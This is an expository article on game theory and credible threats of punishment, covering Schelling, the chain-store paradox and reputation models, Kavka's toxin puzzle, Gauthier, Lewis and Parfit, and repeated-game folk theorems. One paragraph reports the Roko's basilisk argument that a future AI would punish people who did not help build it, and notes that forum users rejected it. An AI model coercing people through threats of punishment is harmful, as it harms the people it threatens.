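# Threats of future punishment that depend on other people's cooperation

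## What a threat is, and how it can depend on other people

A threat is a declared or expected policy of harming someone unless they act as demanded. Armies have threatened to shoot deserters, states threaten tax evaders with fines and prison, and robbers threaten their victims with guns. The punisher is whoever would inflict the harm, and the target is the person whose behaviour the punisher wants to change. Follow-through means that the punisher inflicts the harm after the target disobeys.

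Many threats also depend on people other than the one making the threat and the one being threatened. A deserter facing execution survives if his comrades refuse to shoot him, and a tax office that can prosecute a few evaders could not prosecute a whole country of them. Most of the tools for working out when such threats change what people do come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

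### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) used the word "threat" more narrowly than everyday speech does. He meant a statement that the speaker will do something he "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning in this sense, because he would want to call them anyway. A landowner who says he will shoot is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot. The first landowner only has to tell the trespasser what he will do, while the second has to convince the trespasser that he would act against his own wishes.

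A threat is credible if the punisher would have reason to carry it out if the target did not comply. Schelling imagined someone who threatens to blow up both himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion will not believe him unless he has left himself no choice. People sometimes do commit themselves in this way, which turns the threat into something close to a warning. For example, a driver can approach a crossing too fast to stop, or a negotiator can ensure that backing down would make him look like a coward in public.

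A credible threat does not have to hurt the target more than the punisher. Schelling found the requirement that it must in earlier game theory and rejected it, as does Slantchev (2014) in *National Security Strategy*. Once the target is sure that the punisher will act, the target need only consider their own losses, however much the punisher would also suffer.

Schelling concluded that threats and promises are best seen as two aspects of one tactic, which is to make one's own future conduct depend on what someone else does. A promise is usually a commitment that the other party welcomes, and most threats include a promise to leave those who obey alone. In Schelling's example, a vow to hunt spies relentlessly will not bring them forward unless the authorities also promise immunity to those who confess.

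### The target's calculation

Suppose that complying would cost the target C, that punishment would do the target harm H, and that the target puts the probability of punishment after disobeying at p. A target who weighs harms by their probability complies if

p × H > C.

If disobeying brings a one-in-five chance (p) of a fine of 500, the expected loss is 100, so a person would obey if obeying meant losing 60 but not if it meant losing 150. If people who obey also run some risk of punishment, p has to be the extra risk that disobeying adds. This is why it matters that a threat includes a promise not to punish those who obey.

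In theory, a more severe punishment can make up for a lower probability. A one-in-fifty chance of a 5,000 fine has an expected cost of 100, the same as a certain fine of 100. Someone indifferent to risk will treat the two fines as equivalent, but people who enjoy or dread gambling will not.

Most of the difficulty lies in p, because the punisher has to be in a position to punish, find out about the disobedience, and want to go through with the punishment. Suppose the one-in-five chance above assumed that the punisher would want to go through with it, and the target now comes to think that this would be true only half the time. Then p falls to one in ten and the expected loss falls to 50, so the person who would lose 60 by obeying stops obeying, even though the fine hasn't changed.

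### Empty threats and equilibrium

A game with two moves shows when a target can dismiss a threat altogether. The target moves first and either complies or refuses. If the target refuses, the punisher either punishes or backs down. Higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | Target's payoff | Punisher's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 2 | 3 |
| Target refuses, punisher backs down | 3 | 2 |
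| Target refuses, punisher punishes | 0 | 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A strategy is a complete plan, including what to do at points that play may never reach. This game has two such equilibria. In one, the punisher plans to back down and the target refuses. In the other, the punisher plans to punish any refusal and the target complies. Refusing would then reduce the target's payoff from 2 to 0, and the punisher loses nothing by keeping to the plan because the target never refuses.

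The equilibrium in which the target complies depends on an empty threat. If the target refused, the punisher would get 1 by punishing and 2 by backing down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains that the Nash condition allows empty threats because it is insensitive to what happens "off the path of play".

Game theorists therefore often use a stricter test, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point the game could reach. In a short game, backward induction finds it by starting from the last move and working backwards. Here the punisher does better by backing down after a refusal, and the target foresees this and refuses, which is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the target's calculation, p is zero, so making the punishment more severe does not help, because p times the harm is still zero.

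Now suppose the punisher has staked something in advance and would lose 2 by backing down. Backing down is then worth 0 and punishing is still worth 1, so a target who knows about the stake complies. Any stake above 1 would be enough. With a stake below 1, the punisher would still back down and would also lose the stake. Schelling makes this point about commitments too weak to change the choice.

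Backward induction assumes that both players know the payoffs and reason through the game to its end, but real people do so less reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often have to learn equilibria by playing, and that a player who doubts the other's rationality, or is unsure what the other wants, has reason to allow for unexpected moves. A target who suspects that the punisher is simply vindictive will set p above zero even in the game above.

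### Two games for people who depend on each other

When a threat depends on people other than the punisher and the target, two standard games describe the situation those people face. The table shows one player's payoffs in each game. The other player's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Both cooperate | Player defects alone | Both defect | Player cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
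| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom must decide whether to stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect) without knowing what the other will do. In an example from LessWrong, an online forum for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence, the payoffs are in dollars. If the other player cooperates, defecting pays $15 and cooperating pays $10. If the other player defects, defecting pays $1 and cooperating pays nothing. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating. Any game with payoffs in this order has the same result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry shows, and mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium. Talking beforehand does not help,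 because each player would still gain by breaking any agreement they made.

A threat of punishment can help people cooperate. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people need a government to punish those who break their promises. In the dollar game, if every defector faces an expected penalty of more than 5, defecting brings less than 10 against a cooperator and less than nothing against a defector, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. But someone has to impose the penalty. If that is burdensome and falls to ordinary members of the group, they may face another prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone benefits when wrongdoers are punished but each would rather leave the work to somebody else.

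The stag hunt poses a different problem. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) takes it from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a deer only if all of them stay at their posts. With two hunters, one who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both go after the stag, they get 4 each, but one who tries it alone gets nothing. Nobody is tempted to cheat a partner who is sure to cooperate, since 4 is more than 3. Hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium, and so is hunting hare separately. This is a coordination problem, a situation with several equilibria in which each person's best act depends on what they expect the others to do.

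If the other hunter hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 4q on average, which beats the certain 3 from hunting hare only when q is above 75 percent. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from the stag and so hunts hare. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Suppose that everyone must take part for the hunt to succeed and that each of the others is 90 percent reliable, independently of the rest. The chance that all the others stay is 81 percent with two companions, which is high enough to make the stag worth hunting, but only about 73 percent with three, which is too low. David Hume made the same observation: two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people could hardly do it.

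Such thresholds appear when real people play. Skyrms describes a series of experiments in which hunting stag was the most common choice in the first round, so people do not automatically take the safe option. As group members kept playing with randomly matched partners, some groups settled on all stag and others on all hare, depending on how many stag hunters they had at the start.

The distinction matters for threats because people in a prisoner's dilemma will keep defecting until something changes their payoffs, while people in a stag hunt may need only a reason to expect the others to cooperate.

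### Common knowledge

They do not have such a reason just because each of them privately knows the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else has. When one student says so aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

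Announcing something everyone already knows can change what people do, as an old puzzle shows. Two people at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, which both already know, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped their face. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face, realized that the announcement was about themselves, and wiped their face at the first ring. At the second ring both wipe their faces. Without the announcement neither could have worked this out, because neither could have been sure that the other knew anyone was messy.

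The stag hunt involves the same kind of layered reasoning. Each hunter will go after the stag only if fairly confident that the other will, so each has to consider what the other expects. Common knowledge that both will hunt stag gives them that confidence. Perfect common knowledge may be rare, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews weaker notions that describe real people more plausibly, but threats can likewise depend on what people expect of each other. If everyone in a country hates its ruler but each person believes they are alone in this, the ruler is much safer than one would expect from the number of his enemies.

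### How a threat can hang on others

In an example from Schelling, a robber with a gun and six bullets holds up twenty men. They could overwhelm him if they were willing to lose six men and had a way of deciding which six. He can prevent this by threatening to shoot any two who talk to each other, so that they never reach an agreement, or by announcing that he will shoot whoever moves first, so that nobody wants to begin. His control over the men depends at least as much on what they can say to one another and expect of one another as on the gun.

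Threats can depend on other people, or on the future, in several ways:

- The punisher may not want to follow through. Punishing usually costs something and cannot undo the offence, as when a chain store has threatened a price war against any new rival and a rival opens anyway.
- Punishing may take many people. If each of them leaves it to the others, the target gets off.
- The punisher may be unable to punish everyone. A man who rushes the robber alone will probably be shot; if all twenty rush him, at least fourteen survive.
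- People may expect others to resist. In that case each sees less danger in resisting, and more of them do. The same people might all have obeyed if they had expected obedience.
- The punisher may not yet exist, or may not yet hold power. An exiled prince can vow to punish everyone who failed to support his return, but he will be able to do it only if enough people support him, so the targets themselves help to decide whether there will ever be a punisher.

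Most of these difficulties arise in Roko's basilisk. In 2010, a user called Roko argued on LessWrong that a powerful future artificial intelligence would have an incentive to punish people who had thought of it but had not helped to create it. Other users broadly rejected the argument, objecting that once such a system existed, it would have no real reason to carry out the punishment.

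## Why punish once the offence is over

Once a target has disobeyed, a punisher who considers only future consequences will often prefer not to punish, because doing so would also harm the punisher. Economists have studied this problem most closely using the example of a chain store that threatens new competitors with price wars.

### The chain-store game

The example comes from *The Chain Store Paradox* by the economist Selten (1974; journal version 1978). *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells it as follows. A chain has one branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential rival. The rivals decide one after another whether to open a shop. Whenever one does, the chain's owner either shares the market peacefully or starts a price war. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. The table gives the payoffs in a single town.

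| What happens in the town | Owner's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Rival enters, owner shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, owner starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The owner is the punisher here, and each rival is a target. A price war costs the owner 2 in the town where it happens, but if it scares off even one later rival, the owner gets 5 in that rival's town instead of 2, so fighting early looks worthwhile. An owner who kept every rival out would earn 100 in total, against 40 from sharing all the markets. Trockel points out that even an owner who earned nothing from fighting the first seven rivals would earn more than by sharing if the next nine then stayed away, because those nine towns alone would bring in 45.

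Backward induction leads to the opposite conclusion. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the owner shares the market for a payoff of 2 rather than fighting for 0. The last rival foresees this and enters. In the nineteenth town, a price war would be worthwhile only if it kept the last rival out, but that rival will enter regardless. So the owner shares the nineteenth market too, and the nineteenth rival enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every rival enters and the owner never fights, whether there are twenty towns or a thousand.

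Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, consider an owner who, for whatever reason, has fought every rival so far. By the same logic, the next rival should still confidently expect the owner not to fight, no matter how many price wars came before, because the rival's prediction depends only on what the owner will want to do in the remaining towns.

Selten did not believe that people would behave this way. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) cites a passage in which he wrote that he would try to deter rivals if he were running the chain himself. He added that people with mathematical training tended to accept the proof but would not act on it. He called the result a paradox because the theory conflicted with sensible behaviour, and he suggested that people make decisions at several levels of reasoning and do not always follow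 the most rigorous one. This might explain why a real owner would fight, but it does not show whether a fully rational owner could ever have a good reason to.

### A small doubt about what the owner wants

The economists Milgrom and Roberts found such a reason in 1982, as did Kreps and Wilson in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that same year. Both pairs dropped the assumption that the rivals know exactly what kind of owner they face, a step Kreps and Wilson credit to the game theorist Rosenthal.

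In Kreps and Wilson's model, there is a small chance that the owner is "strong", meaning he would rather fight than share even if there were only one town. Otherwise he is "weak" and has the payoffs in the table. Only the owner knows which he is.

A rival who expects a price war with probability f gets 2 × (1 − f) on average by entering and 1 by staying out, so staying out is better when f is above one half. A weak owner may also fight, to look strong to later rivals, so f can be above one half even if rivals think the owner is probably weak.

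With Selten's payoffs, a rival in Kreps and Wilson's solution stays out when the chance that the owner is strong is above (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns remaining, including the rival's own. If the rivals put that chance at one in ten, the first 17 of the 20 stay out and the 18th enters, because the threshold is one in sixteen with four towns left and one in eight with three left.

Suppose 100 owners are in this position, 10 of them strong and 90 weak. When the eighteenth rival enters, all 10 strong owners fight, and so do 30 of the weak ones. The chance of a price war is 40 percent, which is low enough to make entering worthwhile. If a price war breaks out, the next rival knows that the owner is one of the 40 who fought, 10 of whom are strong. The chance that the owner is strong has risen from one in ten to one in four, and the next rival now expects to do equally well by entering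 or staying out. If the owner shares the market instead, he reveals that he is weak, and both remaining rivals enter.

Weak owners fight a third of the time because neither always fighting nor never fighting would last. If they always fought, the next rival would learn nothing from a price war, and the owner would have lost money on it for no benefit. But if they never fought, everyone would take a single price war as proof that the owner was strong, so every weak owner would want to start one.

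Earlier in the game, a weak owner would certainly fight, because sharing one market would save him 2 but expose him as weak and bring in all the later rivals. His threat is therefore credible, and in most towns he never has to carry it out because the rivals realize this and stay away.

The initial doubt can be tiny, because each additional town halves the doubt needed to deter rivals. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the owner is strong keeps them out as long as more than ten towns remain. Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result by assuming that rivals suspect the owner might simply follow a rule of fighting everyone. If each rival can earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as from peaceful entry, an owner who always fights will face at most 4 entries when that suspicion starts at about one in a thousand, and at most 14 when it starts at one in a billion. These limits hold for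 any number of markets.

### When everyone knows but cannot be sure that the others know

The threat can work even if every rival knows that the owner is weak. The backward induction requires his weakness to be common knowledge, and Milgrom and Roberts construct a small example in which the threat works without that common knowledge.

In one example, a weak owner faces two rivals in turn. A price war costs him 0.2, while keeping a rival out earns him 1 more than sharing the market does. The first rival knows that he is weak. The second rival may also know this, or may think there is an even chance that he is a natural fighter. The owner considers these two cases equally likely. An uncertain second rival who sees him fight will stay out, because entering is worth 0.5 on average and staying out is worth 0.8. If the uncertain rival sees him share the market, they realize that he is weak and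 enter. Fighting the first rival therefore costs the owner 0.2 and gives him an even chance of gaining 1, so he gains 0.3 on average. The first rival foresees the fight and stays out.

This happens even when the second rival knows that the owner is weak. All three people then know it, but the owner still has a reason to fight because he is not sure that the second rival knows.

### What a reputation requires

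These models explain why a punisher might follow through at a loss, but only when there are later targets to impress, those targets can see what happened to the earlier ones, and the punisher cares enough about the future. With Selten's payoffs, Kreps and Wilson's analysis implies that a weak owner who values the next town's profits at less than 40 percent of the present town's will give in to the first rival.

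The target may have a reputation to protect too. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single rival who can try to enter many times and who may be someone who would enter even if a price war were certain. Both sides then have a reason to look tough. Protecting a reputation that was supposed to make punishment unnecessary can therefore lead them to keep fighting at a loss, each hoping that the other will give up first.

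Trockel accepts that such doubt is realistic but thinks it sidesteps Selten's problem, which assumes there is none. He proposes that the owner in effect plans his response before learning whether a rival has entered. The threat to fight can then be part of an equilibrium in which the rival stays out. This does not explain why an owner would stick to the plan after a rival had entered. Trockel does not find the equilibrium plausible for a single town and relies on a long series of towns to make it plausible.

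If there were no last town, the owner would not need his rivals to be in doubt either, because he would always have later rivals to consider. Milgrom and Roberts show that a threat to fight everyone can then be an equilibrium, but so can never fighting.

### A laboratory test

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the reputation theory by having people play a shorter version of the game. One monopolist played eight periods against a series of different entrants. Some monopolists were weak and did best in any single period by giving in, while others were strong and did best by fighting.

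Weak monopolists often fought every entrant in the early periods. This is what people building a reputation would do, and it contradicts the prediction from backward induction. But they also fought in sessions where the experimenters had introduced no strong monopolists. The doubt may have come from the participants' own suspicion that some people just like to fight, or the participants may not have reasoned back from the last period at all.

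However, Jung and colleagues rejected several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model and found important departures from more general models of the same type. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that people punish early to influence later opponents than that they use the calculation above to decide. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) doubt that we can learn much about real markets from the results, because the players had so few options.

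### Binding oneself, delegating and leaving something to chance

A punisher who faces one target on one occasion cannot rely on a reputation. He has to arrange things in advance so that he will want to punish when the time comes, or will have no choice. Schelling discusses several ways to do this, mostly with nuclear deterrence in mind.

One way to make a threat of later punishment credible is to bind oneself in advance. A country can place a small force in an invader's path as a "trip wire", so that an attack would kill its soldiers and make it very hard for its leaders to stay out of the war. It can also make retaliation a matter of national honour. Schelling's example is the Formosa Resolution of 1955, in which the United States Congress authorized the president to defend Taiwan.

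A commitment works better when there is no easier way out. Schelling notes that a country ready to fight a limited war may weaken its threat of massive retaliation, because its enemies will expect it to choose the lesser evil. By contrast, in a traditional story recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Spanish conqueror Cortez burned his ships after landing in Mexico so that his outnumbered soldiers had to fight. He made sure that the Aztecs saw the fire, since a commitment cannot influence an enemy who does not know about it.

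Another method is to hand the decision to someone who will want to punish. Schelling mentions proposals to give nuclear weapons, and the responsibility for using them, to those with the strongest resolve. Similarly, the owner of the chain store could pay branch managers a large bonus for every competitor they drove out of business. A rival would then have to consider the manager's incentives rather than the owner's. But this works only if the owner cannot overrule the manager. If he can, he will do so as soon as a rival enters, and the rival will expect him to.

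Schelling's third device is a threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose two people are in a rowing boat and one refuses to row. He would hardly believe a threat to drown them both, but the other can start rocking the boat. The one rocking it only has to accept some risk that it will capsize, rather than decide to capsize it, and keep rocking until his companion picks up the oars.

The two-move game from the previous section shows why this helps. The target got 2 by complying, 3 by refusing without being punished and 0 by refusing and being punished. If refusing carries a risk r of punishment, it yields 3 × (1 − r) on average, so the target complies once r is above one third. The punisher got 3 if the target complied, 2 by backing down and 1 by punishing, so he would not have carried out a threat of certain punishment. But suppose he can run a single 5 percent risk of disaster and then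 back down if the target still refuses. This is worth doing if the target has a little more than a 5 percent chance of giving in.

One such risk would not sway a target who was sure that no more would follow, but expecting eight in a row would, because the total risk would be just over one third. The outcome then depends on how long each side thinks the other will hold out, and if both misjudge this, the disaster may happen although neither chose it. Binding oneself has a similar danger, because someone who can no longer back down will have to carry out the punishment if the target refuses. When both sides can bind themselves, each has a reason to do it first.

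### Intending to do what one will have no reason to do

A punisher without any of these devices might simply try deciding to punish. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that this is harder than it sounds. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he considered a country that can probably prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliating after the attack would kill a great many innocent people and do no good.

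Kavka concluded that it could be right to intend to retaliate even though it would be wrong to retaliate. He accepted the common view that it is wrong to intend to do something wrong, but only when the main effect of the intention is to bring about the act. An intention to retaliate is different because it makes the occasion for retaliating less likely to arise. But he also thought that a rational and morally good person could not form the intention, because they would know that they had conclusive reasons not to carry it out. To protect their country, such a person would have to try to make themselves less good or less rational.

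*The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) removes the moral question. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money would be in your account tomorrow morning, and you would not have to drink the toxin to keep it. You may not use tricks such as hypnosis or paying someone to punish you if you do not drink.

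In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are offered a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. Most people would gladly accept a day's illness for that much money. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Kavka argued that because you know this now, you cannot really intend to drink. People form intentions because they have reasons to do the thing intended, and a reward for having the intention is not such a reason. A punisher is in much the same position, because the benefit of a threat comes from the target's belief that he will punish, not from the punishment.

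### Gauthier's defence of following through

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it was rational to adopt a threat, knowing what it might require, it is also rational to carry the threat out.

Suppose that an attack would cause a country a loss of 100 and that retaliating would add a loss of 20. Without a threat, the chance of an attack is 50 percent, so the expected loss is 50. A sincere threat reduces the chance to 10 percent. If the country retaliates whenever the threat fails, its expected loss is 10 percent of 120, or 12. Threatening and following through is therefore much better than making no threat.

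A bluff that always worked would be better still, with an expected loss of 10. But if the enemy sees through a bluff, the chance of an attack goes back to 50 percent. In this example, a bluff is worse than a sincere threat if the enemy would see through it more than one time in twenty. Gauthier's argument is meant for situations like this, where other people can judge one's intentions fairly well. The country then can't benefit from the threat unless it is disposed to carry it out. If its leaders decide after an attack that retaliation is pointless, they never had the policy that produced the benefit.

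David Lewis replied in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) that forming an intention and acting on it are separate acts, and that one can be rational when the other is not. When the leaders make the threat, they can still affect whether an attack happens. After an attack, they can only choose between losing 100 and losing 120. Even if it was wise to become people who would retaliate, that does not make it wise to retaliate.

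Derek Parfit supported the same view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an example from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer affect him. Taking the drug is sensible because the robber now has nothing to gain from making threats, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

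Gauthier's defenders can reply that the drugged man is not following a plan, whereas leaders who retaliate are doing what they decided to do for good reasons. This is a fair point about the drug, but it does not answer Lewis's objection. The leaders adopted the plan to prevent an attack, and that reason no longer applies once the attack has happened.

Lewis and Parfit's position also has a drawback. People who accept it cannot make this kind of threat convincingly if others can read their thinking. In the example, they can expect to lose 50, while a follower of Gauthier would lose 12. Lewis and Parfit can accept this, since people may be rewarded for being irrational and still be irrational. Gauthier thought that a theory of rational choice should not leave people worse off in this way. Proponents of logical decision theories later made a similar complaint. On these theories, people should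 choose as if they were settling the output of their decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted.

Lewis also doubted that nuclear deterrence depended on such intentions in practice. A government that has the weapons may deter its enemies because they cannot be sure it would not use them. This fits the reputation models, in which a small doubt about the punisher was enough to deter. If an attacker stands to gain 1 from an attack and to lose 1,000 from retaliation, even a one-in-five-hundred chance of retaliation creates an expected loss of 2, which is more than the gain.

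### Gauthier's revision

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier changed his mind about failed threats. He still thought that a rational person could follow through on a plan when abandoning it would be better from that moment on. But he now required that carrying out the plan leave the person better off than if they had never adopted it.

Drinking the toxin passes this test. Someone who forms the intention and drinks ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither. Keeping a promise often passes too. If two farmers agree to help each other with their harvests, the one who receives help first is still better off after returning it than if they had made no agreement.

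If the country retaliates after its threat has failed to prevent an attack, its total loss is 120, whereas it could have lost at most 100 had it never made the threat. Gauthier therefore came to agree with Lewis and Parfit that carrying out a single failed threat is not rational, although he still held that drinking the toxin is. A rational punisher who knows this in advance cannot sincerely intend to follow through, which is the difficulty Kavka raised.

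The result may depend on whether one applies the test to a single threat or to a whole series. Across 100 separate occasions with the same odds, a country that threatened and always retaliated could expect ten attacks and a total loss of 1,200. Without threats, it could expect fifty attacks and a loss of 5,000. After each act of retaliation, its leaders would be worse off than if they had not made that threat, but far better off than if they had never made any. If later enemies are watching, the leaders also have the chain store owner's ordinary reason to retaliate, because backing down once would make the next threat harder to believe.

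## How repeated dealings make punishment credible, for good rules and bad

People who expect to keep dealing with each other can punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate any more. They don't need a reputation for toughness, like the chain-store owner's, or a way to bind themselves in advance. Game theorists study such dealings as repeated games, in which the same players play the same game many times. If its members are patient enough, a group can uphold both good and terrible rules this way without a government.

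### Grim trigger

Suppose two people repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Each round pays them $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. They cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger.

Whether the threat of punishment works depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with one now. If δ is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar in the round after that is worth 81 cents. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that there will be another round.

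A player who defects against a cooperator gains 5 immediately, but then gets 1 instead of 10 in every later round. Today's value of losing 9 in each of those rounds is 9δ + 9δ² + 9δ³ and so on, which adds up to 9δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

9δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 1), which is about 0.36.

The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect does best by defecting too. Neither would gain by abandoning the punishment alone, so their strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. More generally, patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the single game by threatening to play that equilibrium forever after a violation. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) credits this result to the economist James Friedman.

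The game must have no last round that everyone knows about. If the players know they will meet exactly ten times, backward induction rules out cooperation in every round, just as it ruled out price wars for the chain store. People seldom know exactly when their dealings will end, and *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a LessWrong post, treats an endless game as the simplest way to model that uncertainty.

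Under grim trigger, a single defection by mistake also leaves both players with $1 a round forever. They could instead punish a defection by both defecting for one round and then cooperating again. This costs a cheat $9δ, which outweighs the $5 gain from cheating if δ is at least 0.56, so the milder punishment works if the players are somewhat more patient than grim trigger requires.

### The folk theorem

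Repeated play can support much less attractive arrangements than mutual cooperation. Suppose that one player always cooperates while the other defects in four rounds out of five. The exploited player gets $2 per round on average and the exploiter gets $14. If the exploited player ever defects, both defect from then on and get $1 each per round. A patient enough player will therefore put up with the exploitation.

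The folk theorem describes the full range of possibilities. It has this name because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s, well before anyone wrote it up. It places two conditions on the average payoffs:

- **Feasibility.** The players must be able to produce these averages by some mixture of the outcomes of the single game. Nobody can average $20 in a game that never pays more than $15.
- **Individual rationality.** Each player must get more than their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the dollar game this is $1, because a player can always get at least that much by defecting.

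If the players are patient enough, any set of average payoffs that meets both conditions results from some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players sustain it by holding anyone who departs from the arrangement to that player's minimax payoff forever. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, call it obvious that an equilibrium must meet the two conditions, but it is surprising that almost nothing else is needed.

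The theorem is therefore little help in predicting what people will do. Fair cooperation, exploitation and constant defection are all equilibria of the repeated dollar game. Assuming a fixed number of rounds and a small doubt about the other player, as the reputation models do, doesn't narrow the range much. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long enough two-player game, nearly any outcome the folk theorem allows can be an equilibrium if each player has a tiny suspicion that the other is irrational in the right way. The chain-store models gave a definite answer partly because they assumed only one kind of irrational owner, who always fights.

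### Punishing those who fail to punish

In the dollar game, punishing is easy because defecting is each player's best move anyway. In other games, punishing hurts the punisher. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the punisher gets −2 in every round of punishment while the target gets 0. A threat to punish forever seems empty because the punisher would rather stop.

One remedy is to threaten the punisher as well. Anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target, as does anyone who fails to punish them, and so on. The game theorists Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, showed that such a chain of threats can sustain every outcome covered by the folk theorem if the players do not discount the future at all.

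The chain of threats can fail when players discount future rounds. In the example, punishing is worse for the punisher than for the target, so the punisher must be threatened with a longer punishment than the original one. Enforcing that punishment requires the threat of a still longer one. But distant rounds count for very little, so at some point making a punishment longer hardly makes it worse.

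For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solved this by having both hold down each other's payoffs for a fixed number of rounds and then return to normal play. If either departs from the punishment, the count restarts. A player who refuses to take part may gain a little in that round, but has to wait longer for normal play to resume. The same punishment therefore deters both the original offence and refusal to punish, without ever having to become more severe.

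*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that players need only a normal course of play and one fixed punishment for each player, which begins whenever that player does something wrong. The punishment can be the same whether the player broke the original rule, resisted their own punishment or failed to punish someone else. This scheme can support any course of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can support, as long as the players do not randomize.

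A review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) points out that, oddly, the victim in these schemes often has a reason to punish only because the original wrongdoer would otherwise punish the victim for being lenient.

With three or more players, there may be no way for all of them to hold down each other's payoffs at once. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution was to reward the punishers. After punishing an offender, the others get slightly more in every later round than they would have if they had shirked. This requires a game in which one player can do better without everyone else doing equally well, and it can fail if the players always get the same payoff. In their counterexample, three people each choose between two options, and all of them get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, so they cannot reward a punisher without rewarding the offender too.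 Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4 on average, which is what they would get by each choosing at random.

### A hundred prisoners with dials

Repeated dealings can make punishment credible even when the rule it enforces benefits no one. *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, posted on LessWrong by Jessica Taylor as jessicata (2023), illustrates this with a dialogue between characters named Rowan and Neal. Rowan suggests that if people succeed in building a safe and highly capable AI, they should punish those who had made a good outcome much less likely. Neal warns that deliberately harming others can lead to very bad equilibria, and shows Rowan a simulation of 100 prisoners.

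Each prisoner has a dial that goes from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of all the dials. The prisoners cannot die, and all they want is for it to be cooler. They could set every dial to 30 and be comfortable, but every dial is at 99. They follow a rule that normally requires a setting of 99. If anyone goes below the required setting in one round, the required setting is 100 in the next. Otherwise it returns to 99.

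| What the prisoners do | Temperature in the first round | Temperature afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All stay at 99 | 99 | 99 |
| One turns down to 30 for a single round | 98.31 | 100 for one round, then 99 |
| One turns down to 30 and stays there | 98.31 | 99.3 |
| Two turn down to 30 and stay there | 97.62 | 98.6 |

A prisoner who alone turns the dial down to 30 for one round lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees, but the punishment then raises it a full degree above where it started. A prisoner who stays at 30 forever ends up at 99.3 degrees, because the other 99 dials are at 100. This is the minimax payoff. The folk theorem allows 99 degrees because it is slightly better than 99.3, and it also allows every other temperature from 30 up to just below 99.3.

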